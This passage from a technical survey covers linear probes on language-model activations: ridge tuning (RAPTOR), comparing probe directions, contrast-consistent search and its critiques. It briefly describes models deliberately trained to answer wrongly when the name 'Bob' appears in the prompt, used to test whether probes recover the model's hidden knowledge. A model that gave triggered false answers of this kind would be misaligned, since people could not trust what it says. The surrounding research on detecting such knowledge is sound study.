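The ridge penalty depends on the units of each coordinate. A coordinate with values in the hundreds needs only a small weight to affect the score, so the penalty barely restrains it. Many researchers therefore standardise the activations before training by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation s_j, both computed on the training examples.

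The resulting weights apply to standardised activations. To use them on the original ones, one divides each weight by its standard deviation and adjusts the constant:

ω_j = w_j/s_j, and b_original = b − Σ ω_j × mean_j.

The converted probe gives every example exactly the same score. (A displacement converts the opposite way, by multiplication with s_j.)

Standardising the activations changes the probe's direction even after the weights are converted back to the original units, because the penalty was applied to the weights before conversion. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 1) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 1. With a very strong penalty, a probe trained on the original activations points along (2, 1). A probe trained on standardised activations points along (0.5, 1), which becomes (0.125, 1) after conversion. The two results are 56° apart. Standardising works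 like a crude covariance correction that accounts for each coordinate's variance but ignores correlations between coordinates.

Computing the cosine between weights learned on standardised activations and a mean difference in the original coordinates is a mistake, because the two vectors are in different coordinates. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) converts the weights to the original coordinates first, and mentions the subtler problem that the regularisation penalty still depends on the standardisation.

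### Tuning the penalty with RAPTOR

RAPTOR, short for "Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probes", combines these steps in one recipe. For every layer of a model, Gao and colleagues do the following:

1. Record the activation of the last token of each text, and divide the texts into about 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data.
2. Standardise all activations with the means and standard deviations of the training data.
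3. Fit a logistic probe for each of 100 values of λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples.
4. Keep the λ with the highest validation accuracy. In a tie, the strongest penalty wins.
5. Fit the probe again on the training and validation data together. As there are now more examples, reduce λ in proportion, which keeps the balance between the summed loss and the penalty.
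6. Convert the weights to the original coordinates and scale them to length one.

The method was tested on six language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets cover film-review sentiment (STSA), city locations, sarcastic headlines, factual statements (CounterFact), hate speech (HateXplain) and general claims (Common). Each experiment was repeated with five random splits. The test accuracy reported for each method is from the layer with the best validation accuracy.

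RAPTOR averaged 86.64% over the 36 combinations of model and dataset. This was 3.08 percentage points above the same kind of probe with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, and 3.96 points above the mean difference. Averaging their results over the six models gives these accuracies for each dataset:

| Dataset | Tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | Fixed penalty | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
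| STSA | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Sarcasm | 92.6% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| CounterFact | 84.3% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| HateXplain | 76.1% | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Common | 73.4% | 67.1% | 69.9% |

Most of RAPTOR's advantage over the mean difference came from tuning. Without tuning, logistic regression beat the mean difference by less than one point on average and was almost three points worse on Common. Tuning helped by about 4 to 6 points on the three hardest datasets, by about one point on STSA and sarcasm, and not at all on city locations, where every method scored near the maximum. It probably helped most on the hard datasets because the fixed penalty was too weak for them, so the probe overfitted the training examples.

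The mean-difference classifier and the logistic probes differed in more than their directions. The mean-difference classifier used the original coordinates and set its threshold halfway between the class means, while the logistic probes used standardised features and learned their thresholds. A better threshold for the mean-difference classifier might alone have narrowed the gap.

RAPTOR also did about as well as xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method that averaged 86.37%. RAPTOR led xRFM by 1.94 points on CounterFact. But the lead shrank to 0.01 points when Gao and colleagues put all statements about the same subject into the same part of the data, so rankings this close depend on how one splits the data.

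To explain why λ matters, Gao and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which activations are normally distributed with equal variance in all directions, and the labels depend on a single true direction. The learned weights consist of a part along the true direction and a part at right angles to it, which is noise. Accuracy depends on the ratio of their lengths, and λ changes this ratio. For a given signal strength and suitably scaled λ, the theory predicts that accuracy depends on n/d and not on n alone. Gao and colleagues also varied n with real activations and compared the measured accuracy with the accuracy predicted by a formula based on this theory. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.86 over 12 settings, though in each setting they had picked the penalty that gave the highest correlation.

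### Nearly perpendicular probes

The directions from these methods can be much further apart than their accuracies suggest. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the developer's instruction (the system prompt) contradicts the user's, such as when the developer asks for JSON, a data format, and the user asks for plain prose. They used the activation at the last token of the prompt to try to predict which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow. They computed the mean difference, its covariance-corrected version (with almost no regularisation) and a logistic probe with a ridge penalty.

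They then took the absolute cosine between each pair of directions and averaged it over layers:

| Pair of directions | Mean absolute cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference and covariance-corrected | 0.022 | 89° |
| Mean difference and logistic | 0.069 | 86° |
| Covariance-corrected and logistic | 0.296 | 73° |

Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the mean difference was barely closer to the covariance-corrected direction than a random vector would be. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

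Balp-Straffon and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, for three probes at each method's best layer. The covariance-corrected direction scored 0.97, the logistic probe 0.92 and the mean difference 0.81. A control with shuffled labels stayed at chance. They describe the three probes as equivalent for classification, but these accuracies differ considerably.

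Chance is a weak standard here because some instructions win far more often than others. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore trained another classifier without activations, using only which pair of instructions was in conflict, how each was worded and which of the two came from the developer. This baseline reached 0.80, and the mean difference was only one point better, so it may have detected little more than which conflict the prompt contained. In the other two models, the mean difference did no better than the baseline.

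The remaining probes clearly beat the baseline, by 12 and 17 points in Llama, but the baseline may be too low because it only added up separate contributions from the conflict and from which side issued which instruction. If a model prefers JSON to prose whoever asks for it, the outcome depends on the combination of the two, which an additive classifier cannot represent. A probe on activations might detect that combination without finding any general signal for which side wins. In Qwen and gpt-oss, a probe trained on one category of conflict had an average accuracy of only 0.50 and 0.56 on other categories, which is also evidence against a single shared direction.

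If activations varied equally in all directions, two accurate probes could not be nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose a plane through the centre of such data determines the labels. A probe at an angle θ from the plane's normal would then classify a fraction 1 − θ/180° of examples correctly. Two probes with 90% accuracy would each be 18° from the normal, so at most 36° apart.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make the mean difference and the discriminant direction nearly orthogonal. For example, two coordinates might vary independently within each class. The first averages +10 for one class and −10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 8. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean difference is (20, 0.2), which is almost exactly the first axis and classifies 89% of examples correctly. Dividing each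 component by that coordinate's variance gives the discriminant direction, (0.31, 80), which is almost exactly the second axis and classifies 99% correctly. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.014. Both work because the concept affects both coordinates. The gap between the class means is larger in the first coordinate, but it is larger relative to the standard deviation in the second.

Two probes can also make the same predictions with very different weights if the activations barely vary along some direction. If all activations have the same component along a direction **u**, adding a multiple of **u** to the weights **w** shifts every score by the same amount, and adjusting the bias b cancels the shift. If **u** is perpendicular to **w** and the added vector is ten times as long as **w**, the cosine between the old and new weights is about 0.1, but every prediction stays the same.

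A better way to compare two probes is to ask how similarly they score actual data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations,

**w**_A·Σ_all**w**_B / √((**w**_A·Σ_all**w**_A)(**w**_B·Σ_all**w**_B)),

where Σ_all is the covariance of all activations in the test data, including the gap between the classes. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the two-coordinate example it is 0.85, although the ordinary cosine is almost zero. In that paper's data, the activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied in fewer than 100. The weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well probes did on other kinds of data (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary one was much less informative (R² = 0.56).

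Two directions with similar scores can differ in how well they steer a model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four of their conflicts. Without steering, Llama followed the developer in 13% of its coherent answers. Adding the covariance-corrected direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised this to only 16%. Adding the average of four logistic directions, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 53%.

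## How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) replaces labels with the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues designed it for questions that people might label wrongly or be unable to label. They also designed it for models whose answers are unreliable, for example because the models learned common misconceptions from their training text. CCS uses only the model's activations, not its answers.

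### Contrast pairs

The method starts from yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." These texts are a contrast pair. Exactly one of them is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

The two texts can also end in other answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. For a news article, Burns and colleagues listed the correct topic and a random wrong one, and ended the texts in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Building these pairs requires knowing the correct topic. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds "Yes" or "No" to plain statements like "Cats are mammals".

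The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activation of the last token in each, **a**⁺ for the "Yes" text and **a**⁻ for the "No" text.

### Centring the two versions separately

The two activations differ systematically because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The difference in wording would mislead the search, because a probe that merely detects the word "Yes" also gives opposite results for the two members of every pair. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation, μ⁺, from every **a**⁺ and the average "No" activation, μ⁻, from every **a**⁻.

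In a simplified model, the activations are

**a**⁺ = **c** + **y** + t**v** and **a**⁻ = **c** + **n** − t**v**.

Here **c** is what the question contributes to both texts, **y** and **n** are what the words "Yes" and "No" contribute, and **v** is the truth direction. t is 1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if "No". If the two answers are correct equally often, t averages zero, so subtracting the means removes **y** and **n** but leaves t**v**. The two groups then have the same mean, so by the theorem from *LEACE*, no linear probe can predict which word a text ends in better than a constant output can.

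If "Yes" were always correct, t would be 1 for every question, and centring would remove the effect of truth along with the effect of the words. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the labels in every dataset. Centring removes only the average effect of each word, so if "Yes" changes the activation more after some questions than after others, part of its effect remains.

### The two losses

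CCS applies a linear map and the logistic function to each centred activation, p = σ(**w**·**a** + b), which gives a probability of truth for each text. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when either probability is zero. Training minimises the average of L over all pairs.

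| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term alone has a useless solution. If **w** and b are both zero, every text gets a probability of 0.5, which satisfies the consistency loss. If b is a large negative number, every text gets a probability near zero, which satisfies the confidence loss but labels both members of each pair false. The sum penalises both solutions.

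### From the loss to an answer

Burns and colleagues start from a random **w** of length one and run gradient descent for 1,000 passes over the data. They do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels.

The restarts help because the loss is not convex. If a probe with b = 0 gives consistent probabilities, reversing **w** swaps p⁺ and p⁻ and leaves the loss unchanged. The midpoint between **w** and −**w** is the zero vector, where the loss is 0.25, higher than at either end. This cannot happen with a convex loss. Gradient descent can therefore reach different solutions from different starting points. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) found an average cosine of only 0.78 between CCS directions from repeated runs on the same dataset and model.

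To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For (0.8, 0.3) the average is 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". As Fry and colleagues point out, the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which means when

**w**·(**a**⁺ − **a**⁻) > 0.

The constant b doesn't affect the answer, and neither does anything the two activations share. CCS can therefore answer questions correctly even if no threshold on the score separates true texts from false ones. Fry and colleagues advise against treating its outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, CCS was 52% accurate with activations from the encoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and 98% accurate with those from the decoder, but it was more confident with the encoder activations.

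The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so training does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on the test set and reported the better result. The reported accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%, and tossing a coin for each of 400 questions would give about 52% on average.

They also suggested a way to choose between the two labellings without labelled examples. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that the joint statement falls into is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate the joint statement. The software package described in *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the scores with a learned slope and constant (Platt scaling), and a negative slope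 reverses the labelling.

### The experiments of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The datasets covered sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, whether one text implies or answers another, story completion, yes–no questions and physical common sense. The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrased each task in about nine ways.

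"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compares CCS with the model's zero-shot answer, which is the answer the model assigns a higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the paper shifts the threshold until each answer comes up half the time. This raised zero-shot accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The paper also trains logistic regression on the labels to estimate the best accuracy CCS could reach.

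| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. Most of the 4-point lead over zero-shot answers comes from T5. Across the other four models, the lead averages less than 2 points. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the phrasing of the task, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers.

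Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers get worse by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most models' accuracy hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the added text was unusual, not because the model was imitating false answers. CCS also kept its accuracy only with activations from the encoder; with the decoder's activations, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

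Another test gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from a model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and they put the answer in the middle of the text so that the output at the last token should reveal little about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for their best method using the outputs.

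CCS directions often transferred between tasks, even when the answer words changed from "positive" and "negative" to "Yes" and "No". Directions trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly better than directions trained on each dataset separately. But Burns and colleagues re-centred the activations for each new dataset, which requires a batch of unlabelled pairs from the new task. They also chose the better labelling for each test set, so a direction that pointed towards truth in one task and falsehood in another would still have appeared to transfer.

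CCS sometimes reached good accuracy after training on a single contrast pair, though results varied widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues tested training sets of 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, averaging the accuracy over 32 random samples of each size. For training, they used the phrasing with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which can only be identified with labels.

### Principal components and clusters

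If the two texts in a pair differ mainly in truth, a simpler method may find the same information. After centring, Burns and colleagues computed the difference **a**⁺ − **a**⁻ for every pair and took the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. Questions whose differences score above zero along this direction form one group, and the rest form the other.

To see what this optimises, let V₊ and V₋ be the variances of the scores **w**·**a**⁺ and **w**·**a**⁻ across pairs, and C the covariance between them. The variance of the difference is

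V₊ + V₋ − 2C.

EleutherAI used this identity in a blog post to show that the method implicitly contains both goals of CCS. Large variances correspond to confidence, and a negative covariance corresponds to consistency, since one text's score is then high when the other's is low. If the two texts always get the same score, either 5 or −5, the difference is always zero. If one scores 2 whenever the other scores −2, and each is positive half the time, the difference is 4 or −4 equally often, so its variance is 16.

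Because variance depends on the units of the activations, Burns and colleagues tried a second method, bimodal salience search, which looks for two tight clusters of pair differences. It splits the scores at zero, adds the variances of the two sides and minimises the ratio of this sum to the total variance. Scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give a ratio of 0.4, while −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 give 0.005. Like CCS, this search needs random restarts.

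The principal component averaged 70.1% and the cluster search 70.2%, about one point below CCS. In a smaller set of experiments, where random directions scored 64%, Fry and colleagues found that the principal component scored 73.1% and CCS 71.1%. They concluded that CCS works because of the contrast pairs rather than its particular loss.

EleutherAI tried to improve on the principal component by adding two terms to its objective. One rewards similar scores for paraphrases of the same statement. The other uses labels, and on its own it gives the mean difference as the solution. EleutherAI tested the probes on models trained to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. It trained the probes on Alice's easier questions and tested them on Bob's harder ones. The best combinations of terms reached an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over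 layers, compared with 0.63 for the mean difference and 0.611 for the principal component. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, asked what each CCS loss contributes. They trained probes without a constant term on activations from Llama-2-7B, using a confidence loss that also counts probabilities near one as confident. On five datasets where CCS worked well, its accuracy was 87–100%. With the confidence loss alone it was still 81–100%, but with the consistency loss alone it fell to 60–70%. (Confidence alone can work here because centred scores average zero, so without a constant, a probe cannot call every text false.)

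The confidence loss was originally meant to stop the probe from assigning every text a probability of 0.5. A probe can do this if its weights are zero or, when there are fewer activations than dimensions, if it uses a direction along which the activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem excluded both solutions directly, but probes trained with the consistency loss alone still reached only 58–74% accuracy.

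One explanation is that activations vary very little in some directions. Scores along such a direction stay close to zero and probabilities close to 0.5, so the consistency loss is small whether or not the direction is related to truth. The confidence loss favours directions with more variance, where consistency is more informative. But it does so even when the concept accounts for little of the variance.

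Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to variance. If the two scores in a pair are opposite, their sum is always zero. The variance of the sum is V₊ + V₋ + 2C, and subtracting V₊ + V₋ leaves 2C. Their first method, difference-relative contrast, finds the **w** of length one for which 2C is most negative. The solution is an eigenvector of the matrix

Cov(**a**⁺, **a**⁻) + Cov(**a**⁻, **a**⁺),

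namely the one with the most negative eigenvalue. A standard calculation gives it directly, with no random start. Their second method, ratio-relative contrast, divides by V₊ + V₋ instead of subtracting it. If the two variances are equal, it finds the direction with the most negative correlation between the two scores.

The two-dimensional example from the section on the mean difference shows how these objectives differ. In that example, the concept contributed ±(1, 0), a nuisance feature with variance 4 lay along (0.6, 0.8), and noise added a variance of 0.25 on each axis. Suppose both texts in a pair contain the same amount of the nuisance feature but have independent noise.

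| Objective | Direction | Angle from the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance of the difference (principal component) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Tightest two clusters of differences | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Most negative 2C (difference-relative) | (0.86, −0.51) | 31° |
| Most negative 2C/(V₊ + V₋) (ratio-relative) | (0.81, −0.58) | 36° |
| Smallest variance of the sum | (0.80, −0.60) | 37° |

The nuisance feature cancels when paired activations are subtracted, so their differences show how an activation moves when the concept changes. Their sums show which variation a probe should ignore when reading the concept from a single activation. Schouten and Bloem had hoped to obtain one direction for how activations move and another for reading the concept. But subtracting V₊ + V₋ from the variance of the difference leaves −2C, so the differences and the sums give the same vector. The ratio version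 has the same limitation.

Fry and colleagues had earlier proposed a loss that combines the two variances:

λ(V₊ + V₋ + 2C) − (1 − λ)(V₊ + V₋ − 2C) = (2λ − 1)(V₊ + V₋) + 2C.

It gives the principal component at λ = 0, the difference-relative direction at λ = ½ and the direction that minimizes the variance of the sum at λ = 1. The values of λ that best reproduced CCS were at least 0.9, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the CCS directions. Values chosen for accuracy were often much lower and raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 75.6%, but choosing them required labels.

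On nine datasets, both eigenproblem methods closely matched CCS wherever CCS gave stable results. Where CCS's accuracy depended on the random start, the accuracy of both methods mostly fell between CCS's best and worst runs. The first principal component was less reliable. With activations from the full stop at the end of each city statement, it scored 51%, against 99% for both eigenproblem methods. The second principal component reached 97%, so the activations contained the information needed to classify the statements, but another feature varied more.

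The eigenvalues also indicate how many features differ consistently within the pairs. If truth is the only such feature, a single eigenvalue should stand out. Two stood out on COPA, a dataset where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem inspected the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the first eigenvector mainly distinguished unpleasant answers ("His guests went hungry") from pleasant ones ("His guests were gracious"). The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

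## Whether contrast-consistent search finds truth

CCS often recovers correct answers without labels, but this alone doesn't show that its loss identifies truth. Most of this accuracy might come from the contrast pairs rather than the loss, and other features might satisfy the loss equally well.

### What the pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues found that the top principal component and the cluster search, neither of which uses the CCS loss, were only one to two points less accurate than CCS. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and the principal component question by question and found that they agreed more often than two methods with the same accuracies and independent errors would. (Two such methods, each with 80% accuracy, would agree on 68% of questions.) The agreement suggests that CCS and the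 principal component find similar directions, although some shared errors may come from questions that the model itself gets wrong.

The simplified model from the previous section shows why the choice of loss may matter so little. In that model, a pair's two centred activations differ by exactly 2t**v**, where **v** is the truth direction and t is 1 or −1. Classifying with any direction **w** that isn't at right angles to **v** therefore gets either every question right or every question wrong. Since researchers reverse the labelling when accuracy is below 50%, even a random direction would reach 100%.

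Real pairs also differ in other ways, so random directions do worse than this, but they are a better baseline than 50%. In experiments by Fry and colleagues, about two-thirds of CCS's improvement over chance required no training. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) sampled ten million random directions in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* and also found that directions with reasonable discriminating power were fairly common.

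The CCS loss clearly helps in some cases. On three datasets, Schouten and Bloem found that the principal component scored close to chance (51–56%) while the median CCS run scored 92–98%. One of these datasets was the city statements, with activations from the full stop.

Even when most of its accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, CCS still answers questions without labels. But the original argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. If methods without that loss give much the same answers, the accuracy of those answers is little evidence for the argument.

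### Many accurate directions

CCS also doesn't identify a unique direction. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found several probes with low loss and high accuracy. These experiments ran CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to the previous ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. With a probe trained on all datasets together, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy on UnifiedQA from 92% to 91%.

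A single feature can produce this result, so it doesn't show that the model has at least 20 truth-like features. Suppose one feature adds 1 to each of 100 coordinates when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and each coordinate also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each coordinate then classifies about 98% of statements correctly on its own, and the 100 axes are perpendicular, but the model has only one truth feature, with direction (1, 1, …, 1).

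In the same experiments, deleting the component along the mean difference reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The theorem from *LEACE* predicts this drop for any labels, so it isn't evidence that the model has a single truth direction either.

When CCS can return any of 20 equally accurate, perpendicular directions, the choice matters little for classification. But at most one of them can be the direction along which activations move when a statement becomes true, so the choice matters for claims about how activations move or which direction the model uses.

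### Any labelling can minimise the loss

A more basic objection is that the CCS loss doesn't refer to truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in two theorems. For the first theorem, let h assign 1 or 0 to each question by any rule, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of h and the "No" text a probability of 1 − h. The two probabilities sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even if its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

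The second theorem starts from any probe, with whatever loss it has, and changes its answers without changing the loss. For each question whose answer is to change, it replaces both probabilities with their complements. For example, (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.7). The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, because it only treats probabilities near zero as confident. The theorem therefore uses a symmetric version,

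min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

which is 0.04 both times. (Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ would also reverse the answer, and it leaves even the original loss unchanged.)

These theorems allow a probe to output any probabilities, but a CCS probe has to compute them from a linear score. Farquhar and colleagues say that their proofs don't show that a linear probe can express an arbitrary labelling or that training would find it.

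With a finite training set and enough dimensions, a linear probe can express almost any labelling. Suppose the 2n activations from n contrast pairs are linearly independent before centring, which requires d ≥ 2n. Centring makes the "Yes" activations sum to zero, and likewise the "No" activations, but creates no other linear relations. So for every list of scores in which the "Yes" scores sum to zero and so do the "No" scores, there is a weight vector **w** that produces it.

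Now choose any labelling in which k questions have the answer "Yes" and the other n − k have the answer "No", with at least one of each. Set the constant b to zero, pick a positive number M, and choose **w** to give these scores:

| Chosen answer | Score of the "Yes" text | Score of the "No" text |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | M/k | −M/k |
| No | −M/(n − k) | M/(n − k) |

Each column sums to zero over the n questions, so such a **w** exists. The two scores in each pair are negatives of each other, so their probabilities sum to one and the consistency loss is zero. As M grows, the lower probability in each pair approaches zero, and so does the confidence loss. For three questions with the chosen answers "Yes", "Yes" and "No", M = 10 gives the "Yes" texts scores of 5, 5 and −10, and the average loss is about 0.00003.

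The construction fails if the chosen answer is the same for every question. All "Yes" texts would then need high scores and all "No" texts low ones, but after centring, both groups have the same average score, b.

The condition on dimensions is realistic. For example, 600 questions in one phrasing give 1,200 activations, and GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the activations are linearly independent, a linear probe can get as close as we like to zero loss for each of 2⁶⁰⁰ − 2 labellings, a number with 181 digits.

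A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. A supervised probe with this many dimensions can also fit arbitrary labels, but its labels determine which answers it learns. In CCS, the outcome depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how strongly each feature affects the activations. A probe needs only small weights to give confident probabilities based on a feature with a large effect, so gradient descent tends to find that feature sooner than an arbitrary labelling that needs large weights.

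Testing on held-out questions rules out random labellings, because nothing in a new question would predict its label, but it doesn't rule out real features of the text, such as its topic. Trained probes also don't necessarily satisfy the consistency rule on new questions. In the experiments with UnifiedQA and GPT-J, the loss on held-out questions sometimes exceeded 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. Accuracy stayed high because the answer depends only on which text in the pair has the higher score.

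### Inserted distractions

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews, yes–no questions and texts for topic classification to see which features the methods find in practice. They tested CCS, the principal component and k-means, an algorithm that sorts the pair differences into two clusters. The three models were T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They trained each probe with 50 random seeds.

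In the first experiment, half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", assigned at random, with the same word for both texts in a pair. With Chinchilla and film reviews, all three methods predicted sentiment well without the added words, but only at chance with them. The principal component and k-means predicted the added word instead. CCS also predicted the added word from many of its random starts, with 100% accuracy.

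The effect varied between datasets and models. In topic classification with Chinchilla, the correct answer affected the activations more than the added word did, and the principal component and k-means still found the correct answer. The added word also had less effect on the instruction-trained T5, although some CCS runs on that model still found it.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction, a speaker's opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the instruction-trained T5, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may simply detect whether two words match, rather than represent an opinion, because each text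 gave both Alice's view and the answer as "positive" or "negative".

In the third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice answered correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. It did not state her opinion of the text in question. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would, but did well on other topics. The principal component and k-means methods mostly remained correct.

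Logistic regression trained on the correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the answers. In T5-11B, it solved topic classification where the unsupervised methods were near chance.

### Why prominent features win

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how "Banana" can still affect CCS, even though the word is in both texts of a pair and would be expected to cancel. A network may have a separate direction for a combination of two features, which here would be the answer word ("positive" or "negative") and the added word.

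Let g be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let **u** be the direction for the combination. The centred activations are then

**a**⁺ = **c** + t**v** + g**u** and **a**⁻ = **c** − t**v** − g**u**.

The terms g**u** and t**v** both change sign within each pair, so they satisfy the consistency rule equally well. If **u** and **v** are perpendicular with lengths 3 and 2, the pair differences have a variance of 36 along **u** and 16 along **v**. The top principal component is then **u**, and a probe that uses it identifies the added word in every pair.

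The confidence loss in CCS pushes it toward directions along which the activations extend far, because a weight vector of fixed length can't otherwise produce probabilities close to zero or one. Schouten and Bloem tested this explanation by measuring how much of each learned vector lay within the first few principal components of the activations. On film reviews, vectors trained with the consistency loss alone lay almost entirely outside these components, while CCS vectors lay more within them. Vectors trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first component.

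The same problem can arise without an inserted distraction, as it did with the pleasant and unpleasant answers in COPA. When half of the topic-classification texts were about companies, CCS on T5-11B seemed mostly to detect whether the topic was a company, even with the ordinary prompt.

### Centring within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove such distractions before training. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. In the model above, t**v** and g**u** both cancel in this average, which leaves what the two texts share, including the added word. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages. Within each cluster, the method centres and rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately.

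If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", g is constant within each one, and centring removes g**u**. Truth remains because t still varies between questions within a cluster. The researchers used this procedure only for training. They tested the probes with the ordinary normalisation, so that the direction had to work without the clusters.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B and five other models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. For Mistral, the accuracies on film reviews with distractions were:

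| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The repair usually helped in the other models too, though not in Phi-2 with Alice's opinion.

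The method relies on truth cancelling out when each pair is averaged. If it doesn't, the clusters may separate questions by their correct answers, and centring would remove the truth direction along with the distraction. Small clusters can cause the same problem by chance. The algorithm allowed clusters of five pairs, and if "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, about 6% of such clusters will have the same correct answer for every pair.

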